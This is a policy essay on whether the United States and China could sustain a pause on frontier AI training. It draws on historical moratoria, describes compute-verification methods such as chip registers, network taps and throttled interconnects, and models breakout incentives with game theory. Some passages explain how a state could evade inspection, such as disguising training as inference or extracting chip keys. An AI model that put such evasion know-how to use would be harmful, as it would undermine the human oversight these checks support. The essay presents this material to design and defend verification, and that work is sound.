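In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that they might create a germ that could spread cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues, writing for a committee of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. One kind gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

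The request had no legal force, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. It worked largely because few laboratories yet had the skills, their leaders knew one another, and funders and journals could penalize anyone who ignored it. Researchers and their staff would also have been the first people at risk. In February 1975, about 150 scientists, lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger, such as sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, but they continued to defer the most dangerous experiments.

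The main halt had lasted seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into binding rules for its grantees in June 1976. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared hazards failed to appear. Meanwhile, the work was becoming commercially valuable. Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, was founded in April 1976, and laboratories were soon racing to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977, a team in San Francisco used a bacterial carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and had to destroy the results and start again. Researchers were much better placed to agree on a halt before there were companies with investors.

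The flu pause of 2012 was smaller still. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets through the air. In December 2011, an American advisory board recommended that journals leave out the methods so that nobody could copy them. On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments so that governments and scientists could discuss the risks.

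The researchers kept the pause for just over a year. Sixty days was too short for governments to write new rules, and a World Health Organization meeting in February called for an extension. On January 23, 2013, the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled the conditions for the work. Laboratories funded by the American government had to wait a few more weeks for their conditions. By then the journals had published both papers in full. No inspectors checked the laboratories during the pause, but few people could do the experiments, and the purpose of doing them was to publish the results.

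The American government imposed the next pause itself. In 2014, federal laboratories accidentally exposed workers to anthrax, contaminated a flu sample with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. On October 17, the White House announced that the government would not fund new research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, of which the NIH later allowed 10 to go ahead. On December 19, 2017, after 38 months, the government ended the pause and instead had a panel of officials review each risky proposal before it could be funded.

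A funder can enforce a pause by withholding money, so anyone who depends on its grants risks losing them by cheating. But this pause did not bind companies, private donors or other governments. It was also hard to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016, NIH staff asked whether it applied to bat coronavirus experiments run partly in Wuhan by the American group EcoHealth Alliance. They decided it did not, on condition that the group stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The argument about which experiments were too dangerous continued after the pause ended, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding.

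### Two bans with no end date

A ban can remain in force for decades while one of its members ignores it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, which entered into force in March 1975. The convention prohibits developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, has no end date, and has 189 members. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events justify it, but none has, according to Finke.

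The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet government expanded its weapons program as the treaty came into force, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, a civilian-looking organization founded in the early 1970s. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the program. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. Western governments learned the scale of the program only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

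Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret program of their own until he toured American sites in December 1991. The lack of inspections had concealed the Soviet violation and left the United States with no way to prove that it was complying. Under an AI pause, each government would likewise have reason to suspect the other of continuing in secret. The convention made the weapons disreputable, and few states have been caught with programs since, but a pause on frontier AI could fail if a single government cheated for a few years.

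Restraint on editing human embryos to make babies relies mostly on professional norms and national law. In December 2015, the organizers of an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to proceed before the safety questions were answered and society broadly agreed. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. Since late 2015, Congress has barred American regulators from considering an application, through a clause it must renew with the budget.

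In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited, and a third child followed. Researchers around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made the practice a specific crime. Restraint resumed, and nobody has announced another such birth. But he announced the births himself, so the case is little evidence of whether anybody would have detected a clinic that kept quiet. Commercial pressure is also growing. In 2025, Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos, while three cell and gene therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium.

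### What kept a pause going

The cases differ most in how valuable the forbidden work was and how easily others could see it. The table orders them by how long each pause lasted.

| Case | Length | Commercial value | Military value | Who had to stop | Visibility of cheating | Stated end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Unproven, later very large | Uncertain | Molecular biologists worldwide | Low | When the hazards had been assessed |
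| H5N1 transmission | 12 months | Low | Low | A few dozen laboratories | Low until publication | 60 days |
| Nuclear tests | 34 months | None | Very high | Three governments | High in the air, low underground | One year at first, later none |
| Gain-of-function funding | 38 months | Low | Low | Laboratories with federal money | Moderate, through grant reports | When a new policy was ready |
| Heritable genome editing | Since about 2015 | Possibly large | Low | Clinics and researchers worldwide | Low unless announced | None |
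| Battleships | Almost 15 years | Orders for shipyards | Very high | Five governments | High | End of 1936 |
| Biological weapons | Since 1975 | None | Disputed | All member states | Low | None |

Only the nuclear test moratorium and the gain-of-function pause lasted about two or three years. The moratorium was followed by the most intense testing yet and then by the 1963 test ban treaty, while case-by-case review replaced the gain-of-function pause. The outcomes probably differed because the American government could decide when its own gain-of-function pause would end and what would follow, whereas no government could decide that for its rival's nuclear tests.

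Two of the pauses lasted much longer than announced. The flu researchers promised to stop for 60 days and stopped for a year, and Eisenhower's offer of a one-year halt to nuclear testing led to one of nearly three years. In both cases, the people involved agreed to a short halt when they could not yet have agreed to a long one, and the work that the halt was meant to allow time for was unfinished when it was due to end. An American president might likewise find it easier to announce a six-month halt to frontier training and renew it than to ask for several years at the start. But repeated short extensions would give companies a reason to keep their next training runs ready.

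During the biologists' pauses, somebody was also writing rules under which the work could resume, which made the pauses easier to accept. But a pause of this kind lasts only until the rules are written. The 2014 pause suggests that three years can be enough to design a review process, even if scientists still disagree about the danger. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, a pause that ends when new regulations are published may end too early.

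Restrictions on one activity also pushed effort into others, as a limit on AI training runs alone probably would. Navies built cruisers when a treaty limited their battleships, and during the nuclear test moratorium, weapons laboratories ran tiny experiments that officials had declared exempt. The naval powers took eight years to limit cruisers as well, which would be far too slow for AI.

### Did anyone give up something valuable?

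Skeptics of an AI pause argue that people give up a technology when it is of little use or when they have a good replacement. The record partly supports this. Flu experiments earned almost nothing, and countries with nuclear weapons had little need of biological ones. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already screen embryos instead of editing them. The pause on recombinant DNA ended within months once the technology proved useful. AI companies, by comparison, earn large revenues from their models, and rivals would quickly overtake any company that stopped.

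Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology law, thinks this view underrates how often people have held back. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he lists technologies that governments and companies delayed or abandoned, including weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet internet. His longer survey has about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more study. He argues that historians write about the weapons states built and barely mention the ones they declined to build. People then assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even where fear of the risks, public pressure or a treaty commitment influenced the decision to abandon it.

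Some of his examples are weak. He attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to a perception that gasoline cars were more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. He says Japan's rulers banned firearms, but many historians think they tightly controlled them after 1600 instead. He also lists Edward Teller's plan for a 10,000-megaton bomb, which had no plausible military use. According to Wellerstein, members of the government committee that heard the proposal in 1954 were shocked, and one thought it was an advertising stunt.

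An abandoned project can also be revived. Soviet engineers built a giant hydrogen bomb in 1956, postponed the test because they could not predict its effects, and took the bomb apart in 1958, keeping only the casing. In 1961, Sakharov's team used that casing for a 50-megaton bomb with a far better design. Stopping a project does little to slow a later one if the relevant knowledge keeps improving.

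Nuclear weapons provide stronger counterexamples. By Maas's count, states pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and gave up most of them. South Africa even dismantled six finished bombs. These states gave up a great deal, since nuclear weapons are among the most useful things a threatened government can own. But many of them were under heavy pressure from the United States or under its military protection. Neither the United States nor China has a more powerful ally that could pressure or protect it in the same way.

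The superpowers' limits on missile defense are closer to the situation of two equal rivals. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defenses against each other's missiles. They kept to its main terms for thirty years, with one serious Soviet violation, a radar station that Moscow eventually agreed to tear down. Both had thought missile defense important enough to spend heavily on it, but it was expensive and unreliable, and either side could defeat it by adding missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, when it wanted defenses against smaller states and Russia was too weak to punish it for leaving.

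The battleship holiday and the test moratorium are the best evidence against the skeptics, because rivals who were preparing to fight each other gave up weapons work that their own military leaders wanted. The skeptics' objection still has some force, since submarines and aircraft had already raised doubts about battleships by 1921, and American weapon designers had just finished a large series of tests when the moratorium began. Neither government knew that the halt would last. The two cases establish that rivals can stop valuable military work for several years while they think the balance between them is acceptable, but not that they will keep to a halt when one of them falls behind or wants to change the balance.

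None of these pauses stopped companies from improving a product that already earned them large sums. The Montreal Protocol did end a profitable business, but manufacturers had substitutes to sell. Maas doubts that AI will follow the pattern of his cases. He thinks governments and companies find it easier to abandon a technology if it needs many years of work before it earns anything, if a single institution controls it, or if the public dislikes it. He judged in 2022 that these conditions were weak or absent for AI. Public dislike of AI has grown since then, but profits from it have grown too.

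Scher argues that a country that builds a nuclear weapon gains an advantage over its enemies, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would destroy its builders as well. If leaders in Washington and Beijing believed that, the military value of building one first would disappear, and each would have a selfish reason to stop. The biologists of 1974 were in a similar position, since an escaped germ would have infected people in their own laboratories first. They stopped before anyone had been harmed, but they understood the danger better than anyone and did not need to convince a president or shareholders.

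## How soon could compliance be checked?

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 had no inspectors, and within three years some American officials suspected the Soviet Union of testing in secret. To avoid similar suspicions under a pause on frontier AI, inspectors would have to find out where each country's AI chips are, what the chips are doing, and whether anyone is continuing restricted research. Within months, they could start counting chips and confirming that large sites are off. They would probably need another year or two of engineering to tell whether a working data center is serving customers or training a new model, and they may never be able to detect small research projects.

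Inspectors would still have less to check under a pause than under many other AI agreements. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that governments might want to check, including which safety tests a developer has applied and what evaluations found about a model's abilities. Under a pause, governments would mainly need to know that nobody is making frontier models stronger.

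### What exists and what doesn't

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated how long each verification method would take to design and put in place. They assumed cheaters would have a state's resources and might spend billions of dollars, and they wanted methods that would make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

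| Check | State in December 2026 | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and data centers | Could start with existing methods | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count chips | Could start with existing methods | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images, power records, spies and informants | In use for other purposes | Under 1 year |
| Cutting the power to a site | Possible now | Under 1 year |
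| Slow links between groups of chips | Proposed, using existing parts | 1–2 years |
| Recognizing a chip's work from its power use and data traffic | Tested in research, but not against cheaters | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their own location | Proposed | 2–4 years |
| Sealed security processors attached to chips | Early designs | 2–5 years |
| Re-running samples of work in a data center both sides trust | Proposed | 1–6 years |

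These times assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after September 11, 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the figures. Governments have not yet made that kind of effort, so most of that time is still needed. In June 2026, Scher wrote in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that checks on how chips are used still needed significant research and development.

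### Counting the chips

Owners would first declare how many AI chips they have and where. Inspectors would then visit, compare a random sample of chips with the register, and install cameras and post guards at the gates so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. American and Soviet inspectors similarly watched the gates of each other's missile plants under the INF Treaty. Inspection would be easier if owners moved their chips to a few large sites, and they could still own the chips and use them over the internet.

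New chips are the easiest to track, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The millions of chips already in use are much harder, because no authority has kept track of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The American government failed to stop these shipments, which suggests that it would start a census of chips with poor records. If the Chinese government wanted a pause, it could force owners to declare their chips, but American officials would still have to ask whether it had kept some back itself.

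The forecasters behind Plan A are more optimistic. About 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's July interview. The forecasters think a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute. Even a small share can be a lot of chips, and Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips as well as their share. If a country hid 660,000 H100s and could make them work together, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in 25 minutes.

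Intelligence agencies could look for undeclared sites from the first day. Satellites can photograph construction, and infrared cameras can pick out buildings that stay equally warm day and night, but neither method reliably distinguishes an AI data center from an ordinary one. Power use could also reveal a site. One with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, which is hard to hide on a public grid, though reactors like those on some aircraft carriers could supply that much off the grid. The work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the electricity needed for a hidden project of a given size halves roughly every 18 months.

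The largest sites, by contrast, are becoming easier to see. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a public database of more than 500 clusters of AI chips, and the power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Outsiders could probably confirm that the biggest known sites had stopped, but they could easily miss a secret medium-sized one. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings.

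Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a millisecond can be at most 150 kilometers away. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. If its owner extracted the key, another device could answer in its place while the chip worked elsewhere. Existing chips probably don't protect their keys well enough against a government that has physical possession of the chips.

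### Training or ordinary use?

The simplest way to show that a data center isn't training a model is to cut its power. Inspectors can confirm this from the electricity supply or with heat images, without seeing any code. But a pause should leave existing models in use, and companies can run those models (called inference) on the same chips they use for training.

Inspectors could make a site unsuitable for training by slowing the links between its chips. Training requires thousands of chips to keep exchanging corrections to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, while inference mostly requires them to send out text. For example, a data center could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. If a model has a trillion weights, stored as one byte each, sending one full set of corrections over a link that carries 10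 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours. The same link can carry roughly two million words of text every second.

This method requires only modest changes to existing equipment, and inspectors can check the cables without learning what the model does. One drawback is that it would also hinder image and video generation, which needs faster links. A bigger one is that researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. Developers also increasingly have models generate their own training material, and Scher and Thiergart warn that slow links would do little to stop models from generating it. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a problem before it learns from them, and making those attempts looks much like ordinary use.

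Another method is to recognize a workload from its power use and data traffic, but a cheater could disguise these. If training normally used 40 percent of a chip's capacity and inference used 20 percent, a government could hide a training run by slowing it to 20 percent. The run would take twice as long, but the government might accept that. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose giving inspectors temporary access to the code while they record the normal pattern for each permitted task. Later readings would have to match one of those patterns, which would be much harder to fake. Researchers have identified workloads from such readings, but only when nobody was trying to disguise them.

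The most thorough check is to repeat some of the work. The operator records the inputs and outputs of each task, and inspectors rerun a random sample of tasks and compare the results. A small sample is enough. If inspectors checked one task in a million, an operator who slipped in three million forbidden tasks would have a 95 percent chance of being caught. The difficulty is finding a place to rerun the tasks, because neither government would want its models in a building full of chips that the other might have tampered with.

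MIRI's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that needs no chips trusted by both sides. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on the data center's cables. The operator commits to the records in a way it can't later alter, and computers isolated from the internet re-run random samples. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, people working on the technology have mostly agreed on a basic first version, with devices that fit into existing data centers. They haven't yet shown that it works at full scale. A tap diverts some of the light in an optical cable, and Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that engineers still don't know whether they would have to amplify what remains. They also don't know whether factories could make enough taps in time.

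Plan A's verification supplement gives a timeline of one to two years for the technology, as Astral Codex Ten reports. That is plausible for a working design but may be too short to install it everywhere. Scher and Thiergart thought that mass-producing sensors for the world's AI chips could take many months or a couple of years. If development began in January 2027 and production followed, the equipment would be in place between mid-2028 and early 2031. The faster schedule would meet the two-year window, but the slower one would miss even the three-year window. Money should be a smaller problem. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware cost at under $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center.

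Sealed security processors would let inspectors check more with fewer visits. The processor sits beside an AI chip in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. It can enforce rules that negotiators have not yet written, such as a ban on a new training method. Engineers might design and test a simple version for existing chips in under two years. If they had to build the protection into new AI chips, producing enough of them to make up most of the world's compute would take more than another year.

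### Why a fixed limit leaks

Even perfect monitoring of chips would not hold AI capabilities still, because algorithms keep improving. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite. To keep capability constant, the parties would have to cut the training limit threefold every year, along with the largest cluster that anyone may own without monitoring. Starting from the figures in the draft treaty, the limits would fall like this:

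| Years after the start | Training limit (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |

After about two and a half years, inspectors would have to track every H100. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which might be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

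The draft treaty restricts research to slow this decline. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If algorithms then improved at a tenth of their former pace, the unmonitored cluster would take 25 years to shrink to one chip. That is probably too hopeful, because a small group may find the best ideas first, and AI models could replace some of the missing researchers. But even a threefold slowdown would give inspectors more than seven years before they had to track single chips.

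### Catching forbidden research

A MIRI study that Scher cites found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had required fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The draft treaty would leave a cluster of 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could find all such clusters.

A cheater who wanted to build a frontier model would eventually need a large cluster, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones and have to be tested at scale. Inspectors would be watching most large clusters. Automated tools could review the code of every training run on the monitored clusters and flag any important method that was unknown before the pause. This would stop a private group from using a secret discovery in a monitored data center, but it would not stop a government that had a large hidden data center.

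Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify restrictions on research. The ones that are ready now mostly depend on people. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can help advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. It also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none ever has. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and a pause could put auditors in AI companies in the same way.

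Whistleblowers would be especially valuable against a secret state project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards and asylum for the informant's family. These offers could begin almost at once, but they wouldn't guarantee that anyone comes forward. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people and ran for well over a decade before a senior scientist defected.

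Automation will weaken these human checks. A secret project that needs hundreds of researchers has hundreds of potential informants, but one that uses AI models to do the research needs mainly chips and a few loyal staff. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Inspectors could look for such research by scanning prompts and outputs, as companies already do to catch misuse. But they would have to cover nearly every cluster that can run a capable model, and running one takes relatively few chips. A pause that began before models could do most of the research would therefore be much easier to verify than one that began a year or two later.

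### What would inspectors learn?

Soviet leaders feared in 1958 that inspectors would spy, and American and Chinese leaders have good reason to fear the same now. A data center may hold the weights of a company's best model, its unpublished training methods, customers' private conversations and work for intelligence agencies. An inspector who read the code could learn of a discovery worth billions of dollars.

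The network-tap design tries to avoid this by keeping the records out of the inspectors' hands. Inspectors first receive only a digital fingerprint of each record, which reveals nothing useful about its contents but shows whether anyone has changed it. The re-running then takes place in isolation, with tight limits on what data can leave. If such a system leaked one kilobit a second, stealing a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years, but stealing a one-page description of a new training method would take less than half a minute. The design therefore protects models much better than ideas, which may be what companies most want to keep from their rivals.

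Inspectors could also live on site for a time, with little contact with home, so that some of what they learned would be out of date before they could pass it on. In theory, the problem could be solved entirely by zero-knowledge proofs, mathematical methods that let an operator prove it ran a permitted program without revealing the program or its data. They still take far too much computing for routine use on large models, and MIRI treats them as a fallback in case they improve.

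Military sites are harder to check. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from researchers at Oxford, warns that detailed regulation of AI in weapons and other mobile devices would face severe political challenges. A pause could exempt those devices, because they are too small to train frontier models, but it would have to cover military data centers, or each government could legally continue frontier training there. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities for this reason, and governments would do well to follow that advice before they start negotiating.

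Some people object to the monitoring itself. One reader of an AI Futures Project follow-up post on further research said Plan A trades the risk from superintelligence for "real-time universal monitoring of all compute" by two governments. Scher accepts that governments could use the tools for political repression. That danger would be smaller if inspectors monitored only large data centers. Algorithmic progress would force them to monitor ever smaller computers, which is another reason to slow it.

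### Starting with rough checks

The two governments could begin a rough pause before the new equipment was ready. Each would declare its largest AI sites, shut down the clusters that companies use for frontier training, and let the other check this using power records, satellite images and visits. Smaller declared sites could keep serving existing models while inspectors counted their chips. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. If both governments wanted to, they could start this within months, though a full count of the chips might take most of a year.

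A rough version of the checks would disrupt service for customers more than the finished one. Companies often use the same chips for training and for serving users, so switching off a site would also reduce the supply of existing AI. Governments might be tempted to let big sites keep running if they promised to do only inference. Nobody could fully check that promise until taps or slow links were in place.

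The main risk is that one side would train in secret while the other stopped. Plan A gives a hidden project less than a 10 percent chance of success in its scenario, but it assumes monitoring equipment that a rough pause would lack. A reader also objected that a US rival might gain from cheating even if its hidden project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed the United States. A false alarm could do as much damage as real cheating, because if a government could not prove its innocence, its rival might start training again.

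These risks are probably tolerable for a year or two if the pause starts while frontier research still needs very large clusters and many people. They would be much harder to accept for a decade, or after AI had taken over most of the research. A rough pause therefore needs better tools to be already in development when it begins. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends building a fully verifiable data center and setting up research programs at two federal science agencies. Amodo Design, which develops such tools, also supports the July request by AI company employees for government help in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). None of this work requires a treaty or Chinese consent. If the American government waits for a signed agreement before ordering the equipment, the period when cheating is easiest will be longer by the years it takes to develop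 and produce that equipment.

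## How long could two rivals keep to a pause?

Inspectors deter a government from breaking a pause only if its rival can still act on what they find. The rival's response window is the time it has to act on a breakout before it loses its position. This window can shrink even while both governments comply, because both keep adding chips that could be used in a breakout.

### The temptation to cheat

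Two governments may both prefer a joint pause to a race, yet each may do even better by advancing in secret while the other pauses. If each expects the other to think this way, both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it underlies the most common argument against a pause. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this argument and sums it up as "if we don't build it, then they will".

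An economist at Texas A&M University accepts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and asks how long monitoring could overcome it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives each country these illustrative payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 if the rival never responds | 1.0 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over what follows is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while advancing as the other pauses is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

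### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

In Gan's model, the pause begins when the leading country reaches the Automated Coder milestone. Compute grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀e^(gt)

K₀ is the stock of compute at the start, t is the number of months since then, and g is the growth rate, set at ln(2)/6 so that compute doubles every six months. Recent growth has been close to this, with growing power capacity and more efficient chips together doubling the computing power of the largest data center in a little over six months.

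A second equation describes how fast the following country advances:

dF_B/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ·(F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research. The second is diffusion, meaning whatever the follower learns from the leader's earlier work.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Leader's capability, from 0 (Automated Coder) to 1 (top-expert-dominating AI) | 0 throughout the pause |
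| F_B | Follower's capability on the same scale | −0.058 at the start, six months behind |
| dF_B/dt | Monthly rise in the follower's capability | 0.0076 at first |
| a | Monthly speed of the follower's own research if it had an Automated Coder at the start | 0.0016 |
| γ | Growth rate of research capacity | ln(2)/12, so it doubles every year |
| φ(F_B)/φ(0) | Productivity of research using the follower's models, compared with an Automated Coder | 0.87 at first, 1 on catching up |
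| δ | Share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month | 0.106 |

Research capacity grows half as fast as compute because, in the model, a laboratory needs four times the compute to work twice as fast.

At the start, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. But once the leader stops, it produces nothing new to learn from, and diffusion fades as the gap closes. The follower must then cover the last stretch mostly through its own, much slower research. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the catch-up time is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times the original lead, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. If diffusion supplies four fifths of progress at that point, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice the original lead, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months.

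Two years into a pause, the follower would have 16 times as much compute and could do its own research four times as fast. It would still be as far behind in capability, but if it broke the pause then, it would need only 5.74 months to catch up. An outside observer comparing only the two countries' best models would see no change.

### What deterrence costs

Suppose inspectors would discover an ongoing breakout at an average rate of m findings per month. Their chance of discovering it within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive when

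m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w = 0.383/w

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But each country gains only 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each unit of m, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The monitoring needed to deter cheating reaches that limit at a window of 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. With a shorter window, it costs each country more than the country gains from the pause.

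| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Within the limit of 0.0556? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

Cooperation is "supportable" until month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes 6.89 months. "Supportable" means that both countries would accept the monitoring and neither would gain by cheating. A race remains possible throughout, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

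### Two years, three years, five years

Gan's dates assume a pause planned to last 36 months. A pause with a firm end date is safer toward its end, because the leader restarts before a late breakout can overtake it. In the baseline case, a breakout in month 18.9 would need another 6.9 months to succeed, so a pause that ended by about month 26 would let the leader restart in time. The last column below uses this reasoning to extend the published results.

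| Assumptions | Last month in which cooperation is supportable | Longest pause with a firm end date (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 | 26 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 | 23 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 | 20 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 | 31 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 | 40 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never | 12 |

A two-year pause is therefore possible on the baseline figures if both governments can restart almost immediately. A three-year pause needs much cheaper monitoring. With monitoring costs halved, the date is 31.8 months because a later breakout could not succeed before the pause's planned end at month 36. None of these changes would be enough for the five-year pause in Plan A. By month 48, the follower would need only about two months to catch up, and monitoring would have to cost less than a third of the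 baseline.

Renewing a two-year pause would not return the rivals to where they started, because the chips added during the first two years would still be there. A firm end date would also still leave a reason to cheat, since a follower that cheated in the final months would be less far behind when the leader restarted.

Matched safety research helps because it makes a pause safer without making a breakout faster. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the chance of catastrophe in a 36-month pause by about a third. Each country then gains more by complying, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The countries would have to verify the research too, but the benefit remains unless this raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

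How long a pause could last depends partly on how quickly each side could restart. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the United States needed almost eight months to begin a new series of atmospheric tests. If restarting AI training took that long, a lengthy pause would be ruled out from the first day. AI companies could probably restart within days if they had kept their staff and data centers ready, but negotiators could accidentally make restarting harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements that rely on inspection with agreements that build restrictions into the chips. A country that discovers cheating can respond immediately under inspection, but under built-in restrictions it must first unlock its own chips, while the cheater may already have secretly found a way around them.

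### How far to trust the dates

The model shows how a six-month lead could give the leader a 12-month window to pause, but it isn't evidence that it would, because Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project and chooses the speeds of research and diffusion to fit them. MIRI estimates that a halted United States would keep its lead for only about six months, which matches a version of the model in which the follower relies entirely on its own research. In that version, the window starts at 6.0 months, below the critical 6.89, so a long pause is never supportable. The model's starting lead is reasonable, since Finke puts the American lead at around seven months, but it is uncertain how much Chinese developers depend on American work.

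Nobody can measure the national payoffs either, and small changes to them shift the dates considerably. Under the same formulas, if the value of control rises from 4 to 6, the critical window grows to 8.6 months and cooperation ends after about a year. If control is worth only 2, a breakout is worth no more than a joint pause, so nobody has a reason to cheat. If a race would split control 55–45 in the leader's favor instead of evenly, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8.

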